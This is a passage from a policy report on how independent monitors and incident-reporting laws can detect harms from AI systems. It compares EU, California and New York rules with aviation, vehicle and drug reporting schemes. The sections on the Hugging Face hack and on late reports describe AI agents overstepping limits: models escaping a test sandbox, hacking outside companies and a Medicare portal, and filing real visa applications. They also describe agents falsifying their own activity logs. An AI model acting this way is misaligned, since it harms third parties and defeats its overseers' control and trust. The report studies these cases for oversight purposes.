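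| Article 40 | The harm rate in a random sample, if the request succeeds and covers chats | What the teenagers did next, or anything about smaller chatbots |
| Data donation | What the chatbot told particular teenagers and whether they followed the advice | The rate among all teenagers |
| Test accounts | Whether a 14-year-old who asks for a 500-calorie diet gets one | How many 14-year-olds ask |
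| Public posts and court records | That the harm has happened, and sometimes whether staff knew of it | How common it is |

Only a random sample of real conversations can answer the question directly. If the dietitians read 3,000 of them in a secure room and found 60 with dangerous advice, the harm rate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. If the company counted 500,000 such conversations in a year, about 7,500 to 12,500 of them would have contained dangerous advice.

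Even this would miss minors who say they are adults. The company might estimate ages from how people write, but those estimates will be wrong for some users. The monitor could ask for a second sample from users who say they are adults but mention school or parents in their conversations, and report that result separately.

In December 2026, a monitor can't get that sample without the company's agreement. It can start with test accounts, which might show within weeks that the chatbot gives dangerous advice and under what conditions. It can also collect donated conversations to make the test prompts more realistic. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, a university partner could also file an Article 40 request in January 2027. If the regulator meets its deadline of 80 working days, it would decide around the end of April.

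## Requiring companies to report incidents

A reporting law requires a company to tell an authority when a certain kind of harm occurs, even if nobody outside the company suspects anything. By contrast, a monitor that requests data has to know roughly what it is looking for. An independent monitor benefits from the reports only if the authority publishes them or passes them on.

### The choices in a mandatory scheme

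Lawmakers first have to decide who must report incidents. At Kenwood High School, the provider, Omnilert, knew about the alert, and the school district knew about the police response. If the law had required only providers to report, the harm would have gone unreported unless the district had told Omnilert about it.

A reporting rule also has to define a trigger, the kind of event that a company must report. The trigger can require actual harm or include near misses. It can be a plain fact, such as a death, or a judgement, such as an increase in risk, which companies can dispute for a long time.

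A short deadline produces earlier warnings but less detailed reports, so some schemes ask for a brief notice first and a full account later. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers harm, a company that doesn't look for harm may never have to report any.

The remaining choices are what a report contains, who sees it and what happens to a company that hides something. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, adds the scheme's goal and whether reporters can stay anonymous. The goal affects all the other choices, since a regulator looking for breaches of the law needs names and evidence, while engineers who want to prevent a repeat mostly need to know what failed.

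### The EU, California and New York

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how these systems perform throughout their lives, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. The second duty, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains Article 55's requirements in more detail.

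California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, meaning those that develop the most powerful models. The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider; deployers must alert it and the authorities | The provider | The developer | The developer |
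| Trigger | A serious incident | A serious incident, which under the code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | A "critical safety incident" | Essentially California's definition |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the code adds 5 days for cybersecurity breaches to the limits on the left | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
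| Content | The incident; the provider must then investigate and correct the fault | Under the code, the harm, chain of events, response and root cause, with updates every four weeks | The date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved | A similar short statement |
| Who sees it | National authorities | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state oversight office |
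| Maximum penalty | Set by each country | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force in December 2026 | In practice, no | Yes | Yes | No, from January 2027 |

A serious incident under the EU Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident in California:

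- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

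These definitions treat some of the harms in earlier sections differently. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, who then dies. The death could be a serious incident in the EU if the provider finds it reasonably likely that the chatbot contributed. It would not be a critical safety incident in California, because it did not involve theft of the model, loss of control over it or a catastrophe. A biased recruiting model could also trigger a report in the EU, as a breach of equality law, but not in California or New York.

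The penalties differ just as much. SB 53's fines apply to large developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, it is 0.01%, while the EU could fine the same company $300 million.

### Which EU duties bind now

Much of the published guidance on the EU rules gives outdated dates. The European Commission said in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that Article 73 would apply from August 2026. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards that companies needed were late and national authorities weren't ready.

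The new timetable, set out in *Article 113* of the amended Act, postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements, but doesn't name Articles 72 and 73. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, no system is legally high-risk, so the natural reading is that providers have nothing to report under Article 73, even if a biased system rejects a job applicant.

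Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission can now fine companies that break it. It is therefore the only one of the EU's two incident-reporting duties that a monitor can currently rely on.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face also told the public about the attack before OpenAI did.

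Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's law, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. His office added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Three of California's four categories are easy to rule out, since there is no sign that the hack injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth, deception, is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, although KQED describes it as covering this kind of evaluation. The lawyer would also have to show that the deception materially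 increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to prove or disprove. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but with a criterion this uncertain, a company could easily decide that it needn't report.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI also wants a stronger law, though it previously opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

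### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 required it to.

The disagreement is partly about whether the hack caused serious harm. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that it arguably caused none of the four results that make an incident serious. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure. The Commission says in its guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. Companies that signed the code of practice have accepted a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, which makes it awkward for them to argue that breaches don't count. If the intruders had taken personal data, the case for reporting would be stronger, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. In July, KQED reported that it was still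 unclear whether they had taken any from customers or partners.

The other part is about the model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the reporting duty may therefore not cover a model that escapes during testing. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its first large training run, long before release. OpenAI also said the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, so the exclusion wouldn't necessarily cover every model involved.

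*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right. If the Commission's view of cybersecurity breaches holds, a hack involving a released model is reportable. The same hack by an unreleased model alone might not be, even though it would harm the victim just as much.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and asked for more information, as Fischer and Presta report. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, the Commission's requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In another case, the RubyGems incident, OpenAI sent no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office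 knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may be enough to deal with one incident, but it leaves no standard record to compare with later incidents.

### The American process begun in October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents like these. The government began to design a process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form.

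*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. The force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur during training and testing.

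The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These definitions would easily cover the Hugging Face hack. They exclude cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, because those are closer to ordinary hacking.

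The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. That is far more than the short statement California requires, but the practices are voluntary, and it isn't yet clear what would happen to a company that ignored the White House's demand. The process also covers only control incidents. It excludes the harm a chatbot does by flattering a delusional user, because the chatbot is doing what its operator built it to do.

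### Late reports

In several cases in 2026, companies took weeks or months to tell the people affected. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Fischer and Presta.

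A stricter deadline would have helped in Australia, but not in every case. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. It might well have met a 15-day deadline that starts on discovery, even though the police had held the false tip for more than two months.

To shorten that delay, a law has to make companies look for harm, as Article 72 will when it takes effect, and listen to people outside the company. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Even a company with excellent software for detecting faults could therefore learn of many of them from complaints.

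### Driverless cars and the Cruise crash

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order since June 2021. The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. Companies may have to report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

The 30-second rule is well designed because it doesn't require a company to decide whether its software was to blame for a crash. If a system hands control back to the driver a moment before impact, the company has to report the crash even if it sincerely believes the driver caused it, and NHTSA can judge the cause later. SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to decide whether deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

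NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if its only listed consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. They must report minor driverless crashes only if the damage probably exceeded $1,000, and they send these reports in monthly batches.

The changes save work on crashes that provide little information, but they also make reports from before and after June 2025 harder to compare. A fall in driver-assistance reports after that date could come from safer cars or from the omission of tow-away crashes. Anyone calculating crash rates per mile has to apply the same reporting threshold to both periods. NHTSA could have avoided much of this problem by asking for a monthly count of the crashes it dropped from the reporting requirement.

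Even a clear trigger and a one-day deadline couldn't guarantee an honest report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day and again within ten days, but left the dragging out of both reports.

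The dragging was the most important fact for anyone trying to prevent a repeat, because it revealed a fault in how the car behaved after a collision. Cruise then had to correct that fault across its fleet of 950 cars. Without the dragging, the crash looked like one that a human driver had caused and that the car could hardly have avoided. California's motor vehicle department said it learned about the dragging from another agency and asked Cruise for the video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

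In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. The case suggests that companies should submit the underlying record, such as video, with their reports, and that it helps if more than one authority asks for information. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI let outside investigators in, but they agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly to what it knew.

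NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, which lets outsiders compare companies. Companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential. Tesla has had the descriptions of its crashes withheld, so a reader can see that a Tesla crash occurred and where, but not what the car did.

### AI medical devices and MAUDE

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports of harm from medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again, so reporting one kind of near miss has been compulsory for decades. Hospitals must report deaths too, which gives the FDA a second source.

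Studies of AI devices in MAUDE show that even a large database can reveal little about harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined reports on devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. Of the 943 reports it found, more than 98% concerned fewer than five devices. Those few products are very unlikely to have caused nearly all the harm. Their makers may have reported more diligently, or their faults may have been easier to notice. For the hundreds of other devices, a lack of reports could mean that they caused no harm, that they were little used, or that nobody recognised a software error. For example, a radiologist may never find out that both they and the software missed a tumour.

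The reports that do arrive often omit information investigators need. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. About a quarter described a problem that might involve the AI, and another third (148 reports) didn't contain enough information to tell. The FDA's form was designed for devices such as pumps and hip implants, and has no field for a model's version or input data.

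*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) classified 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Only 16% described harm, and most of the rest described hazards. Someone who read only the reports of harm would have had about 43 cases to learn from instead of 266. Problems with how people used the device made up 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely to involve harm as faults in the device.

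Manufacturers' reports to MAUDE are also sometimes late. Everhart and colleagues (2025) studied more than four million of these reports, on devices of all kinds, and could confirm that the FDA had received them within 30 days in only 71% of cases. About 9% took more than six months to arrive, and many of the rest had missing or impossible dates.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU. The table lists each recommendation with a case that supports it.

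| Recommendation | Case for it |
|---|---|
| Include near misses | Most of the useful reports in Lyell and colleagues' study involved no injury |
| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face hack began in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Cruise left out the most important fact |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI recognised its own models |
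| Specify which data developers must preserve | A third of the AI device reports that Handley and colleagues read were too thin to classify |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI waited to finish its own investigation before telling Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | The EU doesn't require developers to share what they learn |

One of companies' three main objections is the burden of reporting. Suppose a developer records 2,000 near misses a month and each report takes half an hour. The reports would take 1,000 hours a month, which is more than six full-time jobs, and a small company could not afford that. But the laws in question apply to a few very large developers, and NHTSA's use of monthly batches shows that minor events don't need individual attention. A developer could send full reports on serious events and a monthly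 table of the rest, broken down by type, model and outcome.

A better objection is that companies will report too much. If a company faces a fine for not reporting and no penalty for over-reporting, it will report everything, and the few important cases may get lost among thousands of trivial ones. The definition of a near miss therefore has to be narrow. In testing, it is ordinary for a model to try a forbidden action and be stopped by a working barrier. A case is more worrying when the barrier fails and something unplanned, such as an employee happening to notice, prevents the harm. Companies could count the ordinary attempts in the monthly table, which would still show whether they were becoming more common.

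Legal exposure is the hardest of the three to deal with. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what failed and when engineers knew about it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies a little, but it doesn't prevent plaintiffs or prosecutors from reading the report.

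IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. A law should include both. It could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving victims free to obtain the logs, emails and videos behind it. A company that left out something material, as Cruise did, would lose the protection. If the safe harbour also covered the underlying harm, a company could escape a lawsuit by reporting the harm first, and the public would learn about it but the victim would lose the chance of compensation.

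Keeping incident reports secret can also encourage companies to be candid. California's SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, according to the legislature's digest of the bill. That is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but researchers can't compare companies or check the state's judgement unless they can see some of what companies report. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't guarantee publication either. An authority could publish a short version of each report within a few months, giving the company, the model, the type of harm and the correction. It could let approved monitors read the rest under the same security rules as for chat logs.

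From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the reporting threshold, so the first summary may contain very little. If so, readers won't be able to tell whether companies had few serious incidents, interpreted the definition to exclude them, or failed to report them.

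## Gathering reports from workers, users and the public

A reporting law captures only the harms that a company notices and that fit the law's definition. People outside the company often notice other harms. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. If it leaves out a dose, the doctor who was in the room can spot the gap, but the scribe's maker would see a note that looks normal. A chatbot company can read what its product told a user, but the user's spouse is more likely to know that the user then stopped taking their medication.

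In April 2025, users' complaints helped lead OpenAI to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the complaints worked partly because the flattery affected nearly everyone and people could write funny posts about it. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises that had developed over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but they did not lead to change as quickly, probably in part because the problem was harder to fix.

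### Why most people never report

Many people don't know they have anything to report, such as job applicants who never learn that AI screened them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched X for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, points out that less technical users may not recognise such behaviour as noteworthy. Professional developers may recognise it, but confidentiality rules may prevent them from sharing the evidence.

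Others can't find the right form. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) found that when products offered multiple-choice feedback, the choices always covered output quality but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put these options in a submenu, or had a separate "Report" button that users might not think to look for.

People who do report problems may regret it. A few of the AI companion users interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) had reported harmful experiences to the companies, which deflected their complaints, blamed them or did not respond.

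Researchers have studied underreporting for longer in medicine than in AI. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report side effects. The most common reason, found in ten studies, was that patients didn't recognise the reaction, or didn't know that they could report it or how. Six studies found complacency, mostly a belief that only safe drugs reach the market, and six found that patients thought reporting was too much work. Some patients had also heard nothing back about earlier reports.

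Patients often tell someone about a side effect without telling the regulator. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting* (Aslam, Abdul Majid and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian survey in which 77.5% of patients said they would contact their doctor about a side effect, but 82.9% didn't know they could report it themselves. People harmed by AI have no obvious equivalent of the doctor. A monitor could look for the people they do turn to, such as teachers, union representatives and welfare advisers, and ask them to pass cases on.

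The people who report are also unrepresentative. Three of the studies that Costa and colleagues reviewed found a link between education and reporting, and in all three, better-educated patients were more likely to report. If the same is true of reporting about AI, a lack of reports from poorer districts is weak evidence that a benefits algorithm works well there.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

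Workers may also keep quiet because a report could reveal their own mistake. American aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

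The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that its own power to punish pilots would discourage them from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out most of the procedure:

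1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else files a report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. It refers crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names left in.
3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to ask the reporter questions. It then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
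4. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can correct it. NASA also publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It may still learn of a violation in another way, for example from a controller who watched the aircraft stray. In that case it can formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

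- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, and its limits keep it from protecting reckless pilots. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

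NASA now generally receives over 10,000 reports a month. It has received more than 2.3 million in all and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reports now come through airlines rather than directly from individuals. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement* for the system, NASA expected up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 85% of them from their own reporting systems. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

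NASA credits reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with contributing to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical parts of a flight, but admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The case for ASRS therefore depends on particular changes like this one and on how much the industry values it, rather than on a measured fall in deaths.

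An AI version would suit people whose reports would reveal their own mistakes, such as the principal at Kenwood High School who overlooked the cancelled gun alert. Such people usually have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. NASA runs a similar system for railways, under agreements between the rail regulator and the rail companies, that can protect reporters from discipline at work as well as from fines. Hospitals, schools and benefits offices could sign similar agreements. Ordinary chatbot users face no penalty that could be waived, so a monitor has to offer them something else, such as a reply to their report.

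### Yellow Card and VAERS

Drug regulators call unprompted reports of side effects "spontaneous reporting". Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected more than 1.3 million since 1963, and the public is now its largest source, according to the medicines regulator, the MHRA. People can report a side effect without being certain that the medicine caused it. In the year to November 2025, the reports informed advice on the risk of pancreatitis from weight-loss drugs and led to the recall of a mislabelled batch of paracetamol.

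Every NHS web page about a medicine or vaccine links to the MHRA's Yellow Card form, and almost all family doctors can report from the software they already use, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Heart Diseases*. The scheme also accepts reports on medical devices, including AI, according to NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026). A British patient can therefore already report a faulty AI diagnostic tool, but probably not a general chatbot that gives bad medical advice, unless it counts as a medical device.

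VAERS, the American reporting system for vaccines, dates from 1990. It accepts reports from anyone, whether or not the vaccine could plausibly have caused the event, and trained coders assign standard medical terms to each report, as *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* explains. This openness helps catch unexpected harms but also brings in many reports of events that only coincided with vaccination.

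In March 2026 the FDA began to show data from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) on a new public dashboard, updated daily. *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* (CIDRAP, 2026) reported that it was unclear how the agency would check reports that appear so quickly. Despite that headline, *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) points out that people still submit reports through the VAERS website. The dashboard carries warnings that the data can't show how often side effects occur and that a report doesn't prove causation, but Fiscus expects people to misuse the figures anyway. Organizations that monitor AI and publish raw reports about named products should expect people to misuse those reports too.

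### How much these systems miss

The classic review of under-reporting is Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). It covers 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. For serious reactions, the median share unreported was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

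A monitor can't turn reports into a harm rate without measuring under-reporting for the particular harm, place and period. If people report 6% of cases, 60 reports would mean 1,000 cases. But in the middle half of the studies, the share of cases reported ranged from 2% to 18%, so the same 60 reports could easily mean anything from about 330 cases to 3,000.

Spontaneous reporting can still reveal a new harm, because 60 reports of a rare illness may stand out even if another 940 cases go unreported. *Anaphylactic Reactions to COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that VAERS was about as sensitive as other systems in detecting anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

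A reporting system's success also depends on what its form records and how people analyse the reports. Doctors were the first to notice myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by demographic group from the start.

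Many AI harms are hard for the people affected to recognise. If a biased model wrongly refuses someone a loan, the refusal looks to them like any other. Reports will be most useful for harms that a person can recognise from a single experience, and much less useful for small differences in treatment that appear only when someone compares thousands of cases.

### What news-based databases collect

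The best-known public collections of AI incidents draw mainly on news. The OECD's monitor searches the news automatically, while the AI Incident Database lets anyone submit a report, even anonymously. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), each entry in the database links to reports with their text, date and source, and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of incidents in AIAAIC, another public collection, were in the United States and 5.9% were in China. China has about four times as many people and uses a great deal of AI, so language and press coverage probably explain much of the gap.

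Slow harms are a particular problem for children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents from these three collections that involved children. It warns that emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone can report. Every account of these incidents came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

The same bias can make a harmful trait look safe. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) linked only 0.4% of incidents to AI that was too polite, even though excessive agreement has severely harmed some people's mental health. The study suggests that such failures may not be newsworthy or may take time to surface.

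Media attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases submissions to the AI Incident Database, while familiar kinds of failure stop making the news and so are reported less. The paper suggests that this growing under-reporting is probably the much larger effect, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct the database's trends for it.

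### Estimating how much is missing

A monitor can try to estimate the total number of incidents by applying a method called capture-recapture to two incident databases. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and check how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose database A holds 200 incidents and database B holds 150, with 60 in common. A contains 60 of B's 150 incidents, or 40%. If B's incidents are typical of all incidents, A also contains 40% of the total, which must then be 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500. In general:

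estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) ÷ incidents in both

Together the databases hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so they would cover 58% of the total.

That is almost certainly too optimistic, because the method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than other incidents to be in the second. Editors who read the same newspapers will find the same famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Splitting the invented figures into headline stories and the rest shows how large this error can be.

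| Incidents | In A | In B | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline stories | 80 | 60 | 48 | 100 |
| All others | 120 | 90 | 12 | 900 |
| Everything together | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |

The counts in the last row are the same as before, but estimating the two groups separately gives a total of 1,000. A includes 80% of the headline stories in B but only 13% of the other incidents in B. Combining the groups in a single calculation obscures that difference.

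Even a total of 1,000 would include only incidents that reached the news. If journalists reported one incident in ten, the true total would be 10,000 and the databases would contain 2.9% of it. Comparing two news-based databases can't reveal this gap, because every number in the table would stay the same.

Missed matches have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If editors describe the same event differently and fail to match 15 pairs, the true overlap is 75 and the corrected simple estimate falls to 400. Analysts should therefore check the matching by hand before they trust any figure.

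A better method needs a source that doesn't depend on the news. Suppose a random survey of the public found 100 incidents that met the databases' definition, and only five of them were in either database. The databases would then cover about 5% of incidents, and the total would be about 5,800. With so few matches, the plausible range would be wide, from about 2,600 to 18,000, but it would still exclude a total of 500.

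### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues, who first published their proposal in 2025, want to collect reports about one AI system at a time and combine them to find its faults. They call this aggregated individual reporting, and they know of no public scheme for AI that does it and is in mainstream use. A scheme has four elements:

- **The evaluated system** is the product that the reports are about, such as ChatGPT or a bank's lending algorithm.
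- **The affected population** consists of the people who may report. It can include people who never used the product, such as users' families or rejected borrowers.
- **The administrator** collects and analyses the reports. This can be the provider, a deployer or an outside body.
- **The condition for action** is a pattern in the reports that commits the administrator to doing something.

Most existing schemes lack the last element. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes complaints to financial companies, which have to respond to each one. Dai and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in its database, even though academics have found troubling ones. The administrator should set the condition before any reports arrive. Otherwise, when a company objects, the administrator can easily decide that there aren't enough reports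 yet.

Choosing who runs a reporting system involves a trade-off. A provider can withdraw a bad update within hours but can also ignore or hide the results. An outside body can't change the product and knows little beyond what the reports contain, though it can go to the press, a regulator or a court. It may also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking drivers' pay.

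Gathering these reports can still be worthwhile. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them organise and directly influenced legislation. Mozilla ran a similar project on YouTube's recommendations, but its effect is less clear because YouTube responded publicly without ever disclosing whether it had changed anything.

Reports can also be false or malicious. A rival company could invent complaints, and an online crowd could flood the reporting form. It is safest if a pattern of reports triggers an investigation rather than a penalty. False reports would then waste some time but could not get a product banned.

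### A reporting scheme for an AI scribe

Suppose an independent patient-safety body wants to monitor a scribe that 40 hospitals use. The affected population would include the clinicians who sign the notes, the patients they describe, and the pharmacists and family doctors who rely on them. A short form might look like this:

| Question | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| What did the note say, and what should it have said? | Investigators need the error itself, not only a complaint about it |
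| When and at which hospital did this happen? | The hospital can look up the software version, which a patient won't know |
| Are you a clinician, a patient or someone else? | Different groups notice different errors |
| Did the error reach the patient, or did someone catch it first? | This separates harm from near misses |
| Who could this hurt, and how? | The reader may not see why a small change matters |
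| Do you think the scribe caused it? (yes, perhaps, don't know) | People should report even if they are unsure |
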